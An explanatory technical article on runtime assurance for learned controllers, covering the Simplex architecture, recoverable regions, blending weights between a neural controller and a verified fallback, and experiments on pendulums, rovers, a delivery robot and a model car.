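# Blending a learned controller with a hand-designed fallback: how the weight is set and what it guarantees

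## Learned controllers, hand-designed baselines and the weight between them

Blending a learned controller with a hand-designed fallback is a technique from control engineering and machine learning that lets a machine use a controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe. The learned controller is trained on data. The fallback is simpler and usually more cautious, and the engineer who designs it can prove something about its behaviour. A third component, the gate, sets how much each controller contributes to the command sent to the motors. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known early design, the gate switches full control to one controller or the other. Later designs mix the two commands in proportions that change from moment to moment, and in some of them the proportion is also learned.

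### States, actions and rewards

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands, usually many times a second. The measurements that matter for what happens next (the position and speed of a cart, the temperature of a tank) make up the state, and the command is the action. Control engineers call the system the plant and judge a controller by a cost, which should be low. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error, call the controller a policy and judge it by a reward, which should be high. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, compares the two vocabularies.

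A system whose state is a single number is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x be the temperature of some process, in degrees above its set point, and let each time step follow the rule

x(next) = 1.2x + u.

With no action (u = 0), the deviation grows by a fifth at every step, so the process runs away. The heater and cooler are weak, with u limited to between −1 and +1. The operating limit is |x| ≤ 6. Suppose that running hotter yields more product, so the reward at each step is x.

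Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

Many current methods use two neural networks. The actor is the controller, which maps a state to an action. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the return that will follow. For each step of experience, the training program adds the reward received to γ times the critic's estimate for the next state, then adjusts the critic to bring its earlier estimate closer to that sum. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate for u = +1 at x = 4 is 30. The step gives a reward of 4 and leads to x = 5.8, where the critic's estimate is 20. The sum is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so the old estimate of 30 moves down towards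 22.

To train the actor, the program works out which small change in the action would raise the critic's estimate for a given state, then adjusts the actor's parameters to move its output in that direction. In the temperature example, this pushes the actor towards u = +1, because heat is rewarded, unless the reward also includes a penalty for exceeding the limit.

### Why one controller has a proof and the other does not

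This procedure gives no guarantee that covers every state. The critic's estimates are good where experience is plentiful, but elsewhere its errors carry over to the actor. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) points out that training runs can also succeed or fail depending on the random starting parameters and random samples. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares two trained controllers with a hand-designed one on cart-pole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The trained controllers performed better when the pole started close to upright, but at larger starting angles they became less stable and the hand-designed controller did better.

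*Hyperlyve* (2026) presents software that can prove stability for some systems with neural controllers. It divides the state space into the regions defined by the network's structure and tests the stability conditions in each. The paper also shows that the general version of its verification problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which speeds up a different kind of verifier, notes that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become intractable. A learned controller therefore does not come with a proof, and obtaining one may be infeasible for a large system.

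To bring the deviation x to zero, the fallback in the temperature example applies u = −1.2x when that lies within the permitted range, and otherwise full cooling or full heating. At full cooling or heating, the size of the next deviation is 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| exactly when |x| is below 5. So below this limit |x| is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose decrease along every trajectory proves stability. From x = 4, the fallback produces 3.8, 3.56, 3.27 and so on, and reaches zero at the ninth step. With more state variables, engineers often use a linear-quadratic regulator, a controller whose action is a fixed matrix times the state. Li and colleagues compute theirs from a linear model of the system, and in that model the deviation shrinks at least geometrically.

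Cheng and colleagues observe that conventional controllers for complex systems can be far from optimal, or can take great effort to model and design. Here the proof relies on a fallback that cools the process to its set point and so gives up all the extra product. It also relies on the model being accurate. If the true growth factor is 1.25 and not 1.2, full cooling can hold the deviation only up to 4, and the argument above is wrong for deviations between 4 and 5.

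### Inside the limit and already lost

The threshold of 5 matters more than the limit of 6, because above 5 the fallback cannot stop the temperature from eventually passing 6. At x = 5, full cooling gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the temperature holds. Above that, the excess over 5 grows by a fifth per step even at full cooling. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits forever, here |x| ≤ 5. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time to avoid it.

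If the learned controller outputs u = +1 at x = 4, the next state is 5.8, which is still within the limit. Full fallback from there gives 5.96 and then 6.152, which violates the limit. That violation became unavoidable two steps earlier, when the state reached 5.8. A monitor, the component that measures how close the system is to danger, should therefore track the edge of the recoverable region. The usual measure is a safety margin that shrinks to zero at that edge. In the example, the margin is 5 − |x|, which is 1 at x = 4 and negative at x = 5.8.

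### The switch, the blend and the weight w

Let w, the fallback weight, be the fallback's share of the executed action:

executed action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × fallback action.

The learned controller has full control at w = 0, and the fallback has full control at w = 1. A hard switch allows only these two values, while a blend also allows every value between them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the usual switching rule as a threshold on the safety margin. The learned action is used while the margin exceeds a set minimum, and the fallback's action replaces it otherwise.

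At x = 4, with +1 from the learned controller and −1 from the fallback, the next state is 5.8 − 2w. Switching fully to the fallback gives 3.8. The smallest fallback weight that keeps the process recoverable is w = 0.4, which gives an action of +0.2 and a next state of exactly 5. This keeps the process hot, which is what the reward function favors, but leaves no margin. If w stayed at 0.4 for one more step and the learned controller still output +1, the state would reach 6.2, above the recoverable limit of 5, so a safe weight has to change with the state.

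A gate that uses only the current state must allow for the worst learned action, and 1.2x + 1 stays at or below 5 only up to x = 3.33. A hard switch based on this gate must take over at that point, so it rejects harmless actions between x = 3.33 and x = 5. A blend can instead increase w linearly over this range, from 0 to 1, using w = 0.6x − 2.

There are two further arguments for blending. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn that a switch can chatter, or flip back and forth, when the main controller keeps driving the system to the boundary. Cao and colleagues add that while the fallback is in control, the actor does not affect the executed action, so it gets little signal about how to avoid the next intervention. However, a blend does not inherit every property of the controllers it mixes. Any mix of two actions in the permitted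 range also stays in that range, but Li and colleagues prove that a mix of two stable controllers can be unstable.

The main alternative uses no weight. Wang and colleagues describe a filter built on a control barrier function, which is a function of the state that marks out a safe set. At every cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the action closest to the proposed one that still meets a safety condition. If the condition is that the next state be recoverable, the answer at x = 4 is again u = +0.2. With several inputs, though, the closest safe action need not lie on the line between the learned action and the fallback's.

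### One symbol with opposite meanings

The field has no common notation, and the same Greek letter can have opposite meanings. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, use λ for the learned controller's share, while Cao and colleagues use it for the fallback's. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, write β for the fallback's share. Cheng and colleagues let λ rise from zero without a ceiling at 1, so their fallback never quite has full control. Li and colleagues use λ in both senses in one paper, for confidence in the learned controller in their own method and for the weight on the hand-designed one in their review of earlier work. The last column below shows the result in the temperature example when each symbol is 0.9, starting from x = 4 with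 a learned action of +1.

| Paper | Symbol | Fallback weight w | Next state at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | λ, from 0 upward | λ/(1 + λ) | 4.85 |
| Li and colleagues | λ, learned controller's share | 1 − λ | 5.6 |
| Cramer and colleagues | λ, learned controller's share | 1 − λ | 5.6 |
| Tian and colleagues | β, fallback's share | β | 4.0 |
| Cao and colleagues | λ, fallback's share | λ | 4.0 |

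A reader who carries λ = 0.9 from one paper to another can therefore turn a cautious setting into one that loses the process.

### What "guarantee" can mean

Papers on these designs use the word "guarantee" for claims that do not imply one another.

One such claim is that the system never breaks its limits. Proving it usually involves finding a set of states, all within the limits, that the system cannot leave once inside. A hard constraint requires that the limits never be broken, while a soft constraint only penalizes violations, for example by lowering the reward when the system passes 6 degrees. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they need accurate models and lead to somewhat overcautious behavior.

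Stability, a separate guarantee, means that the system returns to its equilibrium. Li and colleagues call a controller exponentially stabilizing if the size of the state after t steps is at most Cγᵗ times its starting size, for some constant C and some γ below 1 (here a rate of decay, unrelated to the discount on rewards). At x = 5, the fallback in the example keeps the limit forever but is not stabilizing, because it never brings the temperature down. A stabilizing controller can also break the limit. With C = 2 and a start at x = 4, the bound allows the state to rise to almost 8 early on. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, treat the two as separate requirements and add stability to a filter that previously enforced only the limits.

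Other guarantees ensure that the combined controller will not earn much less reward than the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proves such a guarantee for a method that keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever data are scarce. Tian and colleagues bound the difference in return between their blend and the fallback by a constant times (1 − w) times the distance between the two actions. These guarantees protect the limits only to the extent that the reward penalizes breaking them. In the example, with no penalty for overheating, a controller that always heats goes from 4 to 5.8, 7.96 and 10.55, and collects a reward of about 28 in its first four steps. The fallback collects about 24 all the way down to zero. The controller that always heats therefore earns more reward than the baseline, even though it breaks the limit at its second step.

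### Questions to ask of a design

The first question about any such design is who or what sets w. Cramer and colleagues sort earlier work by whether the weight is fixed, follows a schedule over training time, depends on where the system is operating, or depends on how uncertain the learned controller is. If a network sets the weight, its training objective matters a good deal, because training only for the reward in the example would push w to zero at x = 4, where it must be at least 0.4 for safety.

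The next thing to check is the proof, if there is one: which of the claims above it establishes, for which controller, and under which assumptions. A guarantee can depend mostly on one assumption, as the small change from 1.2 to 1.25 showed. The last is the experimental evidence, including which system was tested, how often it broke its limits, and whether failures were counted during training or only afterwards. The design with a proof may not perform best in tests. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) describes two versions of the method that keeps the baseline where data are thin. One has a proof, while a looser variant with no theoretical safety guarantee scored higher in its inventors' own benchmarks.

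## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified baseline

The Simplex architecture began as a way to change the software of a running control system. Engineers may want to try a better controller on the real plant, but a mistake in the new code could wreck it. Simplex lets the new controller run and keeps a simple, verified one ready to take over. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described an early version in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Danbing Seto and Lui Sha worked through the mathematics for an inverted pendulum in 1999, and Sha argued for the approach in general in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from Sha's department, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

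Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two sorting routines, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A verified wrapper lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

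Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct before the plant executes it. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might take the plant to a state from which the simple controller cannot stabilize it. The system executes all other commands, even poor ones. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one derived from the 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

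### Computing the recoverable region of a pendulum

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) restates the 1999 pendulum design with all its numbers. A motor drives a cart along a track, and a pole is hinged to the top of the cart. The state s consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart must stay within 1 m of the center and below 1 m/s, and the pole must stay within 15 degrees of upright. The motor accepts between −4.95 and +4.95 volts.

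The construction starts from a linear model, ds/dt = As + Bu, which is accurate near the upright position. Here u is the voltage, and A and B hold constants of the cart, pole and motor. The fallback is u = Fs, where F is a row of four gains, about 0.41, 7.24, 18.63 and 3.67. With the cart at rest and the pole leaning by 5 degrees, the fallback applies 1.63 volts. This voltage makes the pole accelerate back toward upright at 4.7 radians per second squared, whereas without it the pole would accelerate away at 2.5.

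The Lyapunov function is sᵀPs, where P is a symmetric four-by-four matrix. It is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the four entries of the state s. Under the fallback, the state follows ds/dt = (A + BF)s, and sᵀPs decreases along every trajectory if the matrix M = (A + BF)ᵀP + P(A + BF) is negative definite, meaning that sᵀMs is negative for every nonzero s. The states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the upright position. Since sᵀPs cannot rise under the fallback, a state that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it. If the ellipsoid also lies within all the limits, it is a recoverable region, and 1 − sᵀPs can serve as the safety margin.

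Semidefinite programming finds an F and a P that meet these conditions. It is a form of optimization in which the unknowns are matrices and the constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so any local optimum is also global. Replacing the unknowns P and F with P⁻¹ and FP⁻¹ puts all the pendulum's conditions into this form.

The largest position in the ellipsoid is the square root of the first diagonal entry of P⁻¹, which is 1.00 m for the published P. The same calculation gives 1.00 m/s for the velocity and 15.0 degrees for the angle, and the largest voltage the fallback outputs inside the ellipsoid is 4.95 V. The ellipsoid therefore touches every limit and cannot be scaled up.

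The region still leaves out many states that are within the limits. With the cart at rest in the center and the pole leaning by 10 degrees, sᵀPs is 1.03, which is just outside the region. At a lean of 5 degrees it is 0.26, but if the cart is also moving at 0.5 m/s, it is 1.22 or 0.40, depending on the direction. Some of the excluded states may well be recoverable, since the calculation finds only a region that the fallback certainly covers.

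The test takes very little time to compute. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the same kind of monitor for a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm with the pole at its end. Their monitor computed sᵀPs in less than 0.4 microseconds.

### The safety argument

At each time step, the monitor predicts the next state under the learned action. If that state is in the recoverable region R, the gate sets w = 0 and the system applies the learned action. Otherwise, the gate sets w = 1.

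Suppose the state is in R at some step. If w = 0, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked it. If w = 1, the next state is in R because the fallback keeps the state in R once it is there. The system starts in R, so by induction it stays there. Since R lies within the limits, the system never breaks them.

The argument makes no assumption about how the learned controller picks its actions, so it would hold even if the controller output random numbers. The design therefore also works for neural networks, although it dates from the 1990s and was meant for ordinary software, and retraining the network does not require a new proof.

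### What the argument needs

The argument needs a correct model, because both the prediction and the claim that the fallback never leaves R come from it. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. Designs that skip the verification lose every guarantee. Nesti and colleagues tested their region by sampling states on its edge in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered every state they sampled, but they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

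The test must also look at least one step ahead, since a single bad action can carry the system out of R. Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this: the monitor can simulate the model for one step, compute all states reachable within a step, or check the current state against a smaller region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the last as a common technique, with a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts. The temperature example uses this technique with its threshold of 3.33. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their pendulum needs a prediction, but left it out because timing was tight and they expected their region to be well inside the true one. They saw no failure from this in their experiments, but that is evidence about only one pendulum, and the induction no longer applies to it.

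Delay must also be bounded, because an action that arrives late is applied to a state that the monitor did not check. The control loop of the Furuta pendulum runs every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 samples, the round trip from measurement through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest finished 0.02 milliseconds before the next cycle. The monitor therefore checks that the network's output is fresh and switches to the fallback if it is not.

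Finally, the measured state must be accurate. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. If a camera misses an obstacle, the monitor will compute a large safety margin even when the vehicle is about to crash. Sha also requires that faults in the untrusted software not corrupt the simple controller or the monitor. Nesti and colleagues meet this requirement by running the neural network in one virtual machine and the fallback and monitor in another, and only the second has access to the motor.

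### Neural Simplex: returning control and retraining

In the original design, a takeover disabled the untrusted controller until a person re-enabled it. That is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade, but a learned controller that makes only an occasional mistake would lose its high performance after one bad action, until someone re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues therefore add a rule for returning control to the learned controller and a method for retraining it in the meantime.

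Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the takeover test is no longer met could make the system flip back and forth, so they use stricter rules. For the pendulum, the monitor simulates the learned controller for ten steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger a takeover. For a rover that drives among obstacles, the gate switches to the fallback when the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle is below 0.41 m and returns control only when that distance reaches 0.81 m. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. The 0.41 m consists of 0.2 m to brake from the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, a required clearance of 0.2 m, and 1 cm in case an obstacle juts into the blind spot between two sensors. Nesti and colleagues use a simpler rule on their pendulum and wait until sᵀPs has fallen to 0.1, about a third of the way from upright to the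 edge of the ellipsoid. The choice of rule does not affect safety, because the takeover test still runs at every step after the return.

While the fallback is in control, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, but they are not executed. The program simulates each one for one step, assigns a large penalty if the action would take the system out of the recoverable region and the ordinary reward otherwise, and updates the network. For the rover, the penalty is 20,000 points and the bonus for reaching the target is 10,000. The program excludes the fallback's actions from the training data because the network would otherwise learn to imitate the fallback and perform worse.

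A separate experiment on the pendulum supports this choice. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers with the fallback's action replacing every unrecoverable action, both in the plant and in the training data. For others, they kept the unrecoverable action in the data and attached a penalty. After a million training steps, they ran the networks without the fallback from 1,000 starting states. Every run of the networks trained on replacement actions ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties took no unrecoverable actions in 500 steps, probably because, unlike the first group, they had learned the consequences of their own bad actions.

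The three case studies of the full system, all in simulation, gave these results when the learned controller ran without the gate from 1,000 starting states:

| Case | Runs with an unrecoverable action, before retraining | After retraining | Average return, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 100 | 8 | −9,137 and −684 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 | 824 and 2,402 |
| Inverted pendulum | 976 | 0 | 1,711 and 4,547 |

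The rover is the most informative case because its controller had already trained for 5 million steps. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the other two controllers, which left a lot of room for improvement. In 10,000 rover runs with the gate, the fallback took over in 456 and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update. This retraining raised the share of test runs that reached the target from 86.5% to 97.0%, whereas another 3 million steps of ordinary training raised it only to 87.9%. Retraining after takeovers seems to help because it concentrates on states near the edge of the recoverable region, where mistakes matter most. The improvement was not steady, and after the first 20,000 updates the average return was slightly worse than at the start. The retrained controller also failed in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs the gate.

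What the guarantee covers depends on which limit the designer chooses to protect, as the artificial pancreas shows. It doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes and should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. The fallback switches the pump off, since no action can remove insulin already given. Phan and colleagues call a state recoverable if glucose will not fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The guarantee therefore does not cover high glucose, which only the reward discourages.

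### Conservatism and abrupt handover

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes two long-standing complaints engineers have about Simplex.

One problem is that the gate is conservative and switches to the fallback when it doesn't need to. A gate that always chose the fallback would be perfectly safe but would waste the learned controller. Real gates fall between that extreme and the ideal, because nearly every step of their construction errs on the side of caution. An ellipsoid cannot match the true shape of the recoverable region, so it leaves out some recoverable states, and shrinking it by the worst possible motion in one step excludes more. Methods that compute reachable sets enclose them in simpler shapes, and Maderbacher and colleagues explain that the resulting errors accumulate until the region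 is much too small.

The other complaint is that the action can jump at the moment of switching. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a study by Stanley Bak and others of Simplex in heart pacemakers, where a switch between the two controllers could take the heart rate from 65 to 120 beats per minute at once, which can leave the patient dizzy. In a car, a jump in commanded speed feels like a jerk. The safety argument does not prevent such jumps, because it constrains the state but not how much the action changes from one step to the next. If w rose from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the heart rate would change by 5.5 beats per minute at each step.

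Most recent work on Simplex itself aims to reduce its conservatism. Maderbacher and colleagues do this during operation. When the learned controller proposes an action that would leave the known region, the fallback takes over as usual, but the software then analyzes whether the fallback could have kept the system safe from the state the action would have led to. If it can prove this, it adds that state and all the states the fallback would pass through afterwards to the region, so the gate will not intervene there again. If the proof fails, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back into the known region. This saves computation because the region grows only where the learned controller tries to go.

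### Design rules for path tracking

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cases where no convenient ellipsoid is available. The robot delivers parcels on a sidewalk 2 m wide and must stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and limits its speed to 0.5 m/s.

They began by simulating the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Some starting states within the 1 m limit led to oscillations that did not settle in time. The closest of these to the path determined the edge of the region, and the largest deviation recorded from any state inside it was 0.681 m. The robot can move 0.05 m in one control period of 0.05 seconds, so the gate switches to the fallback at 0.631 m. It returns control only after 12.45 seconds, the longest time the fallback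 needed to settle from any state in the region. This waiting period, called a dwell time, prevents rapid switching between two controllers from destabilizing a system that each would stabilize alone.

The team then trained one controller fully and stopped the training of another early to make it unsafe. On a square track in a robot simulator, with 30 runs per controller, the results were:

| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
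|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained, with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained, alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained, with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

The robot stayed within its limit, but with Simplex it was hardly faster than with the fallback alone, and its largest deviation was greater. The 12.45-second dwell time partly explains this. At the fallback's speed, the robot covers about 6 m in that time, and the straight stretches of the track are only 7.5 and 10 m long, so after a takeover at a corner the fallback stays in control for most of the next straight. On a gently curved track, the gate barely slowed the fully trained controller, which averaged 0.543 m/s with it and 0.544 m/s without it.

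The deviation of 0.936 m is also well above 0.681 m, the worst case in the simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which their random paths did not include. The robot stayed within its 1 m limit because the limit left slack above the simulated worst case. A region estimated from samples does not prove anything about situations outside those samples.

### Several fallbacks and a region assembled at run time

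A second paper from the same group replaces the sampled region with a certified one and the single fallback with several. *SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for self-driving cars, had already noted that switching among several controllers can extend the safe region to the union of their regions. It adds that the state must be inside the next controller's region at the moment of the switch.

A fallback can recover from larger errors on some paths than on others, so a region that must be safe for every curve is small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the possible curvatures of the path into narrow bands and compute a separate region for each. They split the range of position and heading errors into small cells and prove, for each cell, that the fallback keeps the robot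 within 1 m of the path and brings it into a small ellipsoid around the path that is safe for every curvature. The computation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and uses only the states that are safe for all of them.

The robot has two fallbacks, and the slower one can recover from more states. The gate lets the learned action through if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, control goes to the fallback whose recovery check the previous action passed. Control may then pass to the faster fallback once the state is inside that fallback's region. The learned controller regains control when the state is back in the small ellipsoid, with no fixed dwell time.

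The researchers tested the design by fault injection. Instead of a learned controller, they used a working controller and temporarily reversed its steering command, which drove the robot off the path. In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, the robot always stayed within the 1 m limit, and looking one step ahead was enough. The average deviation at takeover was 0.44 m with both fallbacks, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with either one alone, so having both let the tested controller deviate slightly further before a fallback took over.

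Outside those equations, one step was far from enough. The next tests used a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot on circular paths. The largest deviations, in meters, were:

| Look-ahead | Simulator with slip and noise | Real robot, one fallback | Real robot, both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 | 11.44 | 10.82 |
| 5 steps | 1.22 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
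| 10 steps | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

An incomplete model can lead to a deviation of 11 m where the proof allows 1 m. The equations leave out slip, motor delay and acceleration limits, so the real robot continues on its wrong course for a while after the fallback takes over. A longer look-ahead allows for this delay by making the gate switch earlier. With a 10-step look-ahead and one fallback, the real robot had no violations in 86 takeovers. With both fallbacks it had 3 violations in 43 takeovers, which Jäger and colleagues trace to switches directly to the faster fallback. Using both fallbacks enlarges the region in theory, but on the real robot it also added a way to fail. A 15-step look-ahead gave no violations in 70 takeovers, but that setting was tuned on this robot and carries no proof. It also gives back some of the room gained from the larger region.

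In a final test, a neural network trained on recordings of human driving controlled the robot along an urban route. With a 12-step look-ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. Excluding activations at the start and end of the route, the fallbacks were active about once per run, for about a second at most. The monitor's decision took 0.03 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms control period, so the larger region adds little computing time on the robot.

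Jäger and colleagues considered blending but decided against it. They argue that a weight that varies with the state makes a proof much harder, because two conflicting controllers can cancel each other out or settle the system at a point that is neither controller's target. They add that a blend with a guarantee may have to bring in the fallback earlier than a switch would, making it more conservative. Their design keeps the jump from w = 0 to w = 1, so the pacemaker problem remains.

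## A model car that learns its blending weight by trial and error

Ramakrishna and colleagues avoid the jump by letting w take values between 0 and 1 and changing it in small steps. In their method, the dynamic-weighted Simplex strategy, a learning program sets the weight. They tested it on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale model car that cost $518 to build and drives itself around indoor tracks made from blue tarps. The car should go as fast as it can while leaving the track as rarely as possible.

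### Two controllers that both leave the track

The learned controller is a neural network adapted from DAVE-II, a network that NVIDIA developed for self-driving cars. It takes the camera image and the car's speed and outputs a steering angle between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The team trained it on 6,000 images they recorded while driving the car by hand on two of their three tracks.

The fallback is a hand-written lane detector with only three steering angles. It searches the left and right parts of the same image for lane markings. If it finds both, it steers straight ahead. If it finds only the left marking, it treats the road as a right-hand curve and steers fully right, and it does the reverse for the right marking. If it finds neither, it treats the car as off the track and stops it. The detector labeled 89.6% of 3,000 test images correctly and recognized 88% of the straight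 segments.

The team first drove 10 laps with each controller alone and counted how often the car left the track. In the curves, the car left the track only once under the fallback at speeds up to 0.35 m/s. At 0.65 m/s, it left 10 times under the fallback and 8 times under the network. On the straights, too, the car was more likely to leave the track under the fallback than under the network at speeds above 0.35 m/s.

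Simplex needs a verified fallback, but Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not always provide high assurance (*Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, an earlier conference paper on the same car). Burruss, Ramakrishna and colleagues add in *DeepNNCar* that Simplex does not improve a system's safety guarantees in such a case, so they propose blending. They hope that two imperfect controllers will do better together than either does alone.

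### Learning the weight from a table

The team uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A table serves as the critic, storing an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Each action changes the blending weight and the speed, while the two controllers still propose the steering angles.

The state consists of the weight w, the speed and the two proposed steering angles. The angles stand in for the car's position on the track, which the car has no sensor to measure. The weight has 21 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the speed has 41. At each step, the program can raise, lower or keep the weight and do the same with the speed, which gives nine actions.

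The reward is speed × (1 − d), where d measures how far the car is from the center of the track. The lane detector sets d to 0 if it finds both markings, 1/2 if it finds one and 10 if it finds none. At 0.4 m/s, the reward is 0.4, 0.2 or −3.6.

The program updates the table after each action, much as it would update a critic. It computes a new estimate using the best stored value for the next state, then moves the old value a tenth of the way toward that estimate.

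With a discount factor of 0.4, a penalty of −3.6 that arrives five steps later counts as only −0.04. Five steps take about 0.65 seconds on this car, so anything further ahead has little effect on the table.

Each exploration run lasted 1,000 steps and began with w = 0.5, and the car's starting position on the track varied between runs. After exploration, the car looked up its current state at every step and took the action with the highest stored value.

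### A fallback weight of at most about 0.20

For comparison, a person tuned a constant weight by trial and error. The weights that each method used most often were:

| Part of the track | Learned w | Hand-tuned w |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Close to a curve | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| In a curve | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The learned values varied by about 0.05 in either direction. When the two proposed angles differ by more than a set threshold, the hand-tuned version applies its weight and slows the car. Otherwise, it follows the network alone and speeds the car up.

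With weights this small, the fallback has little influence. If the network steers straight ahead and the fallback steers 30 degrees right, the learned weight is 0.05 and the car steers 1.5 degrees right. If the network steers 18 degrees right instead, the weight is 0.20 and the car steers 20.4 degrees right. If both steer 30 degrees right, the weight is again 0.20 but has no effect. Across all the angle combinations for which Ramakrishna and colleagues list a weight, the fallback changes the steering by at most about 4 degrees.

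So in right-hand curves, the fallback gets its largest share when the controllers nearly agree. A safety gate should do the opposite, because the fallback matters most when the learned action is wrong. The small weight does help when the lane detector mistakes a straight for a curve. Switching fully to this fallback would then turn the wheels by 30 degrees, whereas a weight of 0.05 limits the error to 1.5 degrees.

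Small steps make the change smooth but slow. Going from 0.05 to 0.20 takes three steps, or 0.4 seconds. Going from 0.05 to full fallback would take 19 steps, or about 2.5 seconds, during which the car would travel a meter at 0.4 m/s. The team found that the car must start its turn at least 9 cm before the edge of the track, so this gate would be too slow to switch fully to the fallback in an emergency.

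### The track tests

In the main test, the car drove 10 laps of the whole track with each of the two controllers alone and with each of the two blends. At 0.65 m/s, the learned blend left the track 3 times, the fewest of the four. Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60% fewer departures for the learned blend than for the network alone and, in their conference paper, 40% fewer for the hand-tuned blend. The learned blend also averaged about 0.4 m/s, faster than the single controllers, which averaged between 0.29 and 0.39 m/s.

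The blends also controlled the car's speed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blending. According to the conference paper, each single controller drove at a constant speed, while the blends varied theirs and the team sorted the departures into speed groups afterwards. The team puts the highest attainable speed at 0.65 m/s on straights and 0.25 m/s in curves. The network alone therefore had to take the curves at 0.65 m/s, while a blend could slow down for them and drive fastest on the straights. Much of the improvement may come from better speed control. A run with the learned speed control and w fixed at 0 would show how much, but the four configurations did not include one.

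The team also ran the test on the track where the program had learned its weights, one of the two tracks that supplied the network's training images. The result is therefore little evidence of how the weights would work on a new track.

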